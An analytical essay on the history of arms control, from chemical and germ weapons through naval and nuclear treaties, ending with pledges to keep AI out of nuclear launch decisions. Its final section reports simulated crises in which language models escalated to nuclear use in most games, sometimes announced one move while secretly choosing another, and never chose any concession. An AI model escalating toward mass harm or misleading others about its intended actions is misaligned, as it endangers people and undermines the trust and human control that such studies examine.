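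The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. According to the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war*, the State Department said Russian forces probably wanted to drive Ukrainian troops out of fortified positions. Devereaux would expect gas to be of some use in this sort of static fighting, although his essay leaves non-lethal agents aside and he doubts that lethal ones would change the balance in Ukraine much. A tear gas grenade is cheap and can force soldiers out of a dugout and into the line of fire.

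So the weapon's low value did not protect the ban here. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, Russia's gain from each grenade is tiny. But Ukraine says it does not use such grenades, which rules out retaliation in kind, and Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion, so being caught has brought little further punishment. Even a tiny gain can make cheating worthwhile if the expected penalty is smaller. The ban still seems to limit use of the deadliest agents, since neither the OPCW's findings nor Ukraine's count points to large-scale use of nerve agents on the front.

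### Germ weapons: two opposite estimates

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. His advisers saw little use for them. Diseases take days to incubate, which makes them nearly useless in battle, and they may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter any attack. But germ weapons could still kill on a large scale, and American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could infect people across very wide areas. That was another reason to give them up, because a cheap weapon of mass killing would help poor countries more than a country that already had a nuclear arsenal.

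The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any action. The United States accepted this without much concern because it had already given up the weapons unilaterally and did not expect a violation to shift the balance of power. The belief that germ weapons had little military value made the treaty easy to sign, but also removed the main reason to insist on checking compliance.

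The Soviet Union sponsored the convention with the United States and Britain. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed weapons as well as making real vaccines and other medical products. Ken Alibek, later its deputy head, said that the whole Soviet programme employed more than 60,000 people at its height in the 1980s, about half of them in Biopreparat. The programme worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could reportedly have produced some 300 tonnes of weapons-grade anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise. A plant like that shortens breakout time without leaving a large stockpile for anyone to find. Many of the figures rest heavily on Alibek's word, but nobody now disputes that this was the largest biological weapons programme in history.

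Soviet work on germ weapons was easy to hide because fermenters and freeze-dryers look much the same whether they are making a vaccine or a weapon. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that believable. Meselson and colleagues could not investigate on site until the 1990s, when they showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

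Insiders revealed the programme's true scale, which satellites never had. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts obstructed and misled them. Alibek defected the following year, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories, and the US State Department has said in recent years that it believes Russia still has an offensive programme.

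Scientific ambition was one reason Moscow wanted weapons that Washington considered useless. Leading biologists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, told the leadership that genetic engineering would produce new kinds of weapon and that the country was falling behind. They also badly needed money for their field, which Stalin's favourite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had wrecked by suppressing genetics. Another reason was that many Soviet officials assumed the American renunciation was a trick. In his 1999 memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that he believed this until December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found nothing. He also writes that planners intended smallpox and plague for long-range missiles aimed at American cities. It remains unclear how the generals expected this to help them in a war that would already have gone nuclear.

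The United States and the Soviet Union had similar nuclear arsenals and much the same scientific literature, but only the United States thought germ weapons dispensable. A limit needs every important party either to think the weapon dispensable or to have some other reason to comply. An analyst in Washington in 1972 who expected the Biological Weapons Convention to last because germ weapons had little value would have been right about only one of the two main parties. Scharre and Lamberth call the convention "generally successful, with some exceptions". That is fair as a count of states, since most have probably never had a germ weapon, but the exception was a superpower with the biggest programme ever built.

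Later attempts to add inspections faced the transparency-security trade-off. Members spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that visits would expose biodefence work and drug companies' commercial secrets without catching a determined cheat.

### Landmines and cluster munitions: leaving by the front door

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make or keep antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person approaches or touches them. Scharre and Lamberth record that by 2022, 164 states had joined, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China had not joined. By the same year, 123 states had joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most weapons that scatter small explosives over an area, and no signatory had used these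 weapons.

The rules exempt the weapons governments most wanted to keep. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, even with a device that kills anyone who tampers with them. Australia made sure that the definition of a cluster munition excluded one of its artillery shells, which releases two anti-tank charges. Devereaux noted that few states expecting a conventional war had signed either treaty, and that many members could count on American weapons if one came. Scharre and Lamberth made a similar point in 2022. In the calm after the Cold War, many governments probably felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using.

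Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led its neighbours to reconsider the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, and governments of countries bordering Russia concluded that mines could help defend them too. Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
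|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states explained in a joint statement in March 2025 why they wanted to leave the landmine treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably, and that their armed forces needed more freedom in how they defended the alliance's eastern flank. They promised to keep respecting the laws of war. Finland, which has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia and had considered leaving as early as 2014, made a similar argument a few weeks later.

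Mines had hardly changed since these countries signed the treaty, but the countries had become more likely to need them, much as the arrival of American warships changed the value of guns in Japan. Reciprocity could not keep the departing states in the treaty, because Russia, the enemy they feared, had never joined and did not limit its own use of mines in return.

The states that left the landmine treaty did not need to cheat, because any member may withdraw on six months' notice. Better inspections would have made no difference. The treaty's one safeguard is that if a departing state is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war is over. Ukraine could not leave for that reason, so it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, and several members objected that the treaty does not allow this. The safeguard may even have led the other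 states to leave sooner, since a state that expects an attack has to leave before it comes.

Norway also borders Russia, but its government decided in 2025 to stay in the mine treaty, arguing that the stigma on mines was worth preserving. Norway may also have less use for mines than Finland, because its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north. Still, its decision is at least some evidence that a government can face the same threat and decide that the norm matters more.

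The 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has no inspectors either, and the horror of the injury alone would have given few people reason to expect it to last. As Scharre and Lamberth remark, it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one. Governments acted when a Chinese manufacturer was already offering such a laser for sale. They banned only lasers designed to blind permanently, so armies kept their dazzling lasers and could still attack cameras and gunsights. Because the protocol defines the weapon by its purpose, it did not go out of date as lasers improved. A frightened government has little reason to leave the protocol, because it can already get most of the same military effect without breaking the rule. Finland and Poland, by contrast, concluded that nothing they were still allowed to use would fully replace mines.

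## Limits on valuable weapons: warships, missiles and nuclear tests

Rival states have agreed to limit the weapons they most wanted, and some of those limits held for thirty years. The limits covered battleships, the most expensive weapons of their day, and long-range nuclear missiles, which are as destructive as any weapon. Limits can therefore last even on weapons of great military value.

### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

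After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all building bigger battleships and struggling to pay for them. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they joined France and Italy in capping their fleets of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The limits were 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years. The United States abandoned eleven it had already begun, and in 1924 its navy sank one of them, the three-quarters-finished *Washington*, as a target.

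Japan wanted seven tons of warships for every ten American tons but accepted six. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, that promise gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia.

The treaty had no inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman found in British cabinet papers that officials thought them unnecessary. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies and journalists could see it. The Admiralty wrote that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies might not notice a few hundred extra tons, but officials thought such a small excess hardly mattered.

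The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces for years but never agreed on any. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men. Inspectors might have overcome these difficulties. Allied officers had supervised German disarmament after 1919, and British and French officials thought the method worked. But from the mid-1920s Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union, out of the inspectors' reach.

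But Britain did not want inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked. Inspections would have shown France how little help Britain could give. American officials likewise worried about what Japan might learn about the Philippines' defences.

The navies shifted to building ships that the treaty restricted less. It capped the size of a cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so navies built many of about that size. A conference in Geneva failed to stop this in 1927. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only for Britain, the United States and Japan. Japan also cheated by building several cruisers heavier than it declared.

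Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, whose limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan then began work on the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, behind screens that kept foreign navies from learning the size of its guns. But the ship entered service only in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice. By then the United States had commissioned two new battleships. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the naval treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade, even though the powers kept arming in other ways.

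### Nuclear tests, 1963

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, which would also give them a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that no technical expert had worked out either number. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept.

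Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests could point to a real way of cheating, which was to set off the bomb in a large enough underground cavity that it shook the surrounding rock much less. It was unclear whether a cheat could dig such a cavity, hide the work and contain the explosion. Opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulties and the consequences of being caught.

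In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Other countries could detect the banned tests without entering the country that carried them out. An explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris that foreign aircraft can collect, and from October 1963 the United States used satellites to look for the flash.

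Testing moved underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Some underground explosions leaked radioactive debris across a border, which was technically a violation, but neither superpower withdrew over this, and the treaty is still in force. France and China never signed it, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

Governments did not agree to ban underground tests until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. By then an international group of scientists had spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor such a ban. The treaty has still not entered into force. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), American and Chinese officials met quietly this year to discuss American allegations that China has resumed testing.

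### Missile launchers and missile defences, 1972

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences against such missiles. Neither provided for inspectors, because satellites could photograph missile silos. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide its weapons from them.

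Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a similar American proposal in 1964 to freeze missile forces, which failed. They attribute the different outcomes to better satellites. This is plausible, but the balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. By 1972 it had caught up.

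The freeze did not limit warheads, and satellite images showed how many silos each side had but not how many warheads each missile carried. Both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing.

The limit on defences followed from the logic of nuclear deterrence. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, it might hope to strike first and survive the counterattack. The other side would build more missiles to keep its ability to retaliate.

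Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, badly wanted missile defences. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, they expected American electronics and computing to produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 they proposed a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and only the vice president's vote saved it. Laird and Packard then backed a strict treaty because it would limit the Soviet Union to roughly what Congress would let the United States build.

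When Congress seemed willing to pay for more sites, the Pentagon changed its mind and demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The final treaty allowed each side two, later reduced to one. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test would have proved a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. They also wanted a withdrawal clause so that it could leave the treaty once full deployment became possible.

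The Soviet Union did cheat. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar further inland could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

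The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, ending it, so that it could build defences against countries such as North Korea. The Soviet Union had warned that it might respond to a US withdrawal by leaving START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia stayed in anyway, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes, and signed a further agreement on warheads in 2002.

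### Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 to 2019

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellite monitoring alone could not verify the ban, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. In 1986 the United States began to favour narrower inspections that gave access to only one missile factory. A sensor at the gate would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the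 permitted ones. Both sides understood that they might miss some violations, but judged that they would detect the important ones.

By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Both kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled.

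American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. They said Russia fired it over a banned distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile of the banned range. Washington made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

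The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a previously banned type of missile later that month. Another reason to leave was that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of these missiles.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that cheating does not always destroy an agreement or prevent new ones. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty and START I while the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was still open. Even a treaty that one side is violating can be worth keeping for the information it provides. Since 1972, treaties between the two countries have set up joint commissions to deal with suspected breaches.

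Egel and Vaynman's other main example, SALT II, is weaker. The Soviet Union also violated this 1979 agreement on long-range weapons, by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. President Reagan cited Soviet violations when he abandoned the agreement's limits in 1986, although Egel and Vaynman say that the violations did not lead to its collapse. A violation seems most dangerous to a treaty when the other side already has reasons to leave. In the 1980s Congress did not want to pay for large missile defences, so the United States would have gained little by leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty over one radar. By 2019, when the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, many American officials wanted to counter China with the kind of missiles it banned.

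### New START and what followed

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It also capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700, and launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800. The last cap was meant to keep either side from stockpiling spare launchers, which would have let it exceed the other limits more quickly.

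Each country could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. In ten of them, inspectors could visit an operational base, choose a missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The two countries also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over the treaty's lifetime, according to Michigan Public (2026).

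Some disputes remained. The US Navy sealed four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines to meet the limits, but Russian officials doubted whether they could keep verifying that the tubes were sealed, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*.

Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation because of American support for Ukraine. The US State Department judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during 2024 but found no large-scale breach. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the department reached this view without inspections. Unilateral monitoring was therefore still good enough to rule out a big violation.

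The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump first called this a good idea, but told an interviewer in January that "if it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement. Negotiations on a new agreement have not begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no limits or timetable. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

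The Federation of American Scientists estimated how quickly the United States could now deploy more warheads.

| Step | Possible extra warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Load stored bombs and cruise missiles onto bombers | up to 800 | days or weeks for weapons already at the bases |
| Add warheads to submarine missiles | realistically 400–500 | many months |
| Add warheads to land-based missiles and refill 50 empty silos | up to 400 | several years for the silos |

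Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200–300 to its submarines and hundreds more to its bombers. If both countries added as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The federation thinks this highly unlikely but expects some increases over the next few years.

### Fewer treaties with inspectors

The end of New START is part of a longer decline. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University. They did the work during a two-day research event in April 2026 and sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight:

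- verified compliance, where an independent body has the right to check what states report;
- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks;
- consultation, where members can raise concerns but no binding procedure follows;
- no oversight at all.

Agreements with no oversight were the largest of the four groups, at nearly 40 per cent of the total. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

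Wan and colleagues regard agreements without oversight as fragile. But their scale measures only the oversight a treaty provides for, and states can sometimes observe compliance without it. The Washington Naval Treaty had no arrangements for checking compliance, but states could count each other's battleships. The low count for the 2000s also exaggerates the decline, because several agreements from the 1990s were still in force and did not need replacing. The later losses are better evidence of a decline, since nothing has replaced the INF Treaty or New START.

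They conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. Egel and Vaynman argue instead that states can negotiate without trusting each other to comply, as long as each believes the other also gains from the deal. The INF talks support their view. American negotiators insisted on inspections because they did not trust Moscow.

### Did the treaties limit only what nobody needed?

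Sceptics explain these successes by saying that states give up what they no longer want, so arms talks merely confirm the existing balance of forces. An analysis by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, lends this some support. It describes the New START limits as "a comfortable level" at which both sides could stay for some time, and adds that both had already cut their arsenals faster than the earlier START treaties required.

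The 1963 test ban also fits this explanation fairly well, because the superpowers could keep developing warheads underground. The SALT I freeze fits it fairly well too, because it left both sides free to add warheads.

In the other cases, states appear to have valued the weapons they gave up. A government with no use for battleships would not have been building eleven. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy all of its SS-20s, its main intermediate-range missiles, only about a decade after it began deploying them. Mikhail Gorbachev may have accepted the terms because he was in a weak position at home and needed a deal, but that does not mean the missiles were worthless.

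The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a mixed case. Congress would not have paid for twelve missile-defense sites anyway, so the United States gave up little in the short run. But Laird and Packard thought the technology valuable enough to fight for the right to test it, and they feared what the Soviet Union would build without a treaty.

Even New START's limits, though comfortable, restricted the parties. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen the sealed submarine tubes, with work to begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to expire. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that such treaties repeatedly slowed rivals' nuclear programmes and sometimes halted them. Nobody can know exactly how many weapons the two countries would have built without them.

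### What made these limits possible

The parties could monitor most of what they had agreed to limit. They could count battleships using spies and silos using satellites, and the INF negotiators found a way to inspect mobile missiles without giving away too many other secrets. States usually left an activity unrestricted if they could not monitor it well enough, as with aircraft in the 1920s and underground nuclear tests in 1963.

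Breakout was also slow in most of these cases. Battleships took about four years to build, and a nationwide missile defence would have needed large radars that satellites could spot well before they were finished. Bombers under New START were an exception, because crews could load them within days or weeks.

This was tolerable under New START because both countries kept a secure deterrent, with enough nuclear weapons to destroy an attacker even after a first strike. A few hundred extra warheads on bombers would not have let either country disarm the other. The Washington treaty gave its members weaker protection. With fewer American battleships and no fortified American bases near Japan, the American and Japanese navies would each have found it hard to attack the other near its home waters.

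The low-value criterion should therefore measure the value of secretly exceeding the permitted number instead of the value of the weapon itself. The record fits Coe and Vaynman's expectation that caps need less checking than bans. But the INF Treaty shows that a ban can also last for decades if both sides keep other weapons that can do much the same job.

All these treaties also had few essential parties, two in most cases and five for the Washington Naval Treaty. That made bargaining easier but left the limits vulnerable to arms buildups by countries outside them. China's missiles helped to end the INF Treaty, and the United States now wants China included in any successor to New START. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the US Defense Department puts China's stockpile in the low 600s, nearly triple its size in 2020, and expects it to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has long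 refused to join such talks because its arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

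## Keeping AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons

Most nuclear-armed states have made some version of a promise that people, not AI systems, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This promise is much harder to monitor than a limit on battleships or missile silos, because it concerns software and procedures inside a state's most secret installations. Even so, these states may well keep it, because few of them would gain much by letting a machine decide.

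### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control works in three steps. The first is warning, in which satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within about a minute, radars pick up the missiles later in flight, and officers judge whether the attack is real. The second is the decision. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and would normally choose among plans the military has prepared. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine off the coast takes much less. A president who wanted to respond before the missiles landed might have only a few minutes to think. In the third step, orders go to submarine, bomber and missile crews, who check that an order is genuine before they carry it out.

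AI could help people at each step or take their place.

| Step | AI as an aid | AI in place of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | sort sensor data and filter out false alarms | declare that an attack is under way |
| Decision | summarise intelligence, predict the enemy's response, rank the options | choose to launch |
| Transmission | route messages around damaged links | fire without any action by a crew |

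### What governments have promised

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, invited China and Russia to join the United States in declaring that AI would never make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes those words from the White House account of their meeting. The pledge does not define human control, and it covers the decision but not the warning that leads to it.

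*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have also said in some form that humans will stay in control. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have not. The British and French version is broader than the American and Chinese one because it promises human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" covers at least some of the warning and advice a leader receives.

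Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their Washington summit in September 2026 but reached no formal agreement on it, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments did plan a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan calls these confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they are voluntary and include no verification or enforcement. The same description fits the 2024 pledge, and the declaration that Trump, Putin and Xi issued at Shenzhen this November was also non-binding.

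The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution proposed by Mexico, calls for human control and oversight of the entire nuclear command, control and communications system. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that bar AI from autonomously initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons.

A committee of the Assembly approved the text in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, which RSIS's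 *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from Singapore, describes as unsurprising.

Seven governments had made the promise themselves and then declined to support a resolution demanding something similar. The United States objected partly to the forum. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it also opposed a companion resolution on military AI, which it said could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". Its delegate told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was China and Russia's refusal to engage in meaningful arms control, not a shortage of conferences or joint statements, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

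Other countries criticised the text itself. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the wording might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Egypt, which also voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear powers, which still did not support it.

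The scope of the resolution probably mattered too, because a government can sincerely intend never to let a machine launch its missiles and still reject demands about its radars and communications, or refuse to publish how it controls them. Mexico has kept up its campaign. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over them at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

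### What a state would gain by letting a machine decide

A state would break the promise by linking its warning sensors to its weapons through a program that could order a launch without human approval. It could then launch faster, and would have some assurance of retaliating even if an attack killed its leaders. These advantages matter little to a state whose weapons can survive a first strike. Submarines hidden at sea can fire days after an attack, so their government does not have to act within minutes.

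States have also relied on people to prepare for the possible death of a leader. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Each British prime minister writes letters of instruction that submarine captains keep in a safe and open only if an attack has destroyed the government. These arrangements can do the same military job as an AI system, and Crootof thinks the existence of such alternatives is one of the traits that help a ban succeed.

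A mistake, on the other hand, could destroy the state that made it. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites' sensors had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust. A system that launched missiles automatically on that warning could have started a nuclear war, and the Soviet Union would have suffered American retaliation.

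In Coe and Vaynman's model, the gain from cheating would therefore be close to zero for a state with secure weapons, or even negative.

An automated arsenal might still be useful in bargaining, because an enemy cannot hope to scare a machine into backing down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because they reduce human control. But a state can only frighten its rival with such a system by revealing it, so nobody would need inspectors to detect cheating for this purpose.

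### The case for a dead hand

A state has more to gain from automating the decision to launch if it fears losing its leaders and its weapons in the first minutes of a war. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders worried that American missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow before they had time to respond. They built Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if they were killed. It entered service in 1985.

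Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on only in a crisis. If its sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting firing orders to the surviving missiles. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership kept the officers in the system. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

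Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether an alarm was real. This is a serious argument for guaranteed retaliation, but it does not show that a machine has to make the final choice, since Perimeter provided that reassurance while leaving the choice to people in a bunker.

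In a 2019 article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions the president had made in advance. In one sense a human would still make the decision, but before any attack. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving less time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order, and that a president might not be able to do all three in time.

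This proposal is weak because the president cannot decide in advance whether a particular alarm is real. The machine would have to judge that without any examples of a nuclear missile attack to learn from. Faster missiles also do little to threaten submarines at sea. Lowther and McGiffin's concern about communications is stronger, since a submarine cannot serve as a deterrent if no order can reach it, but delegation and airborne command posts address that problem without handing the decision to software. Soon after the article appeared, Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and was otherwise enthusiastic about AI, ruled out using it for nuclear command and control.

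The argument for a dead hand is stronger for North Korea, which has no proven force of missile submarines and whose enemies have talked openly about killing its leadership. Its 2022 law says that if an attack endangers its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This may mean standing orders to officers rather than a computer, but it shows that a dead hand would be most valuable to states that fear an attack could stop them from retaliating.

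AI could also help states find their rivals' submarines and mobile missiles by improving the analysis of satellite images and underwater sensor data. More governments would then have reason to fear a disarming strike, and the promise to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons could lose its appeal, much as the landmine ban did for Finland.

### Language models in simulated crises

Recent experiments offer some evidence of how a current AI system would act if a government let it decide. Payne, who teaches at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In each turn, the two models playing assessed the crisis and predicted each other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

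| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above the use of tactical weapons, so the first column may include some games in which a model made the threat without firing anything. In 95 per cent of games, both sides at least sent a nuclear signal, such as putting forces on alert, but that figure does not measure use.

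Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. The other two came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more violent one. In both, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme move, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline, reaching the level of tactical nuclear use in every such game, compared with 17 per cent of games without one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

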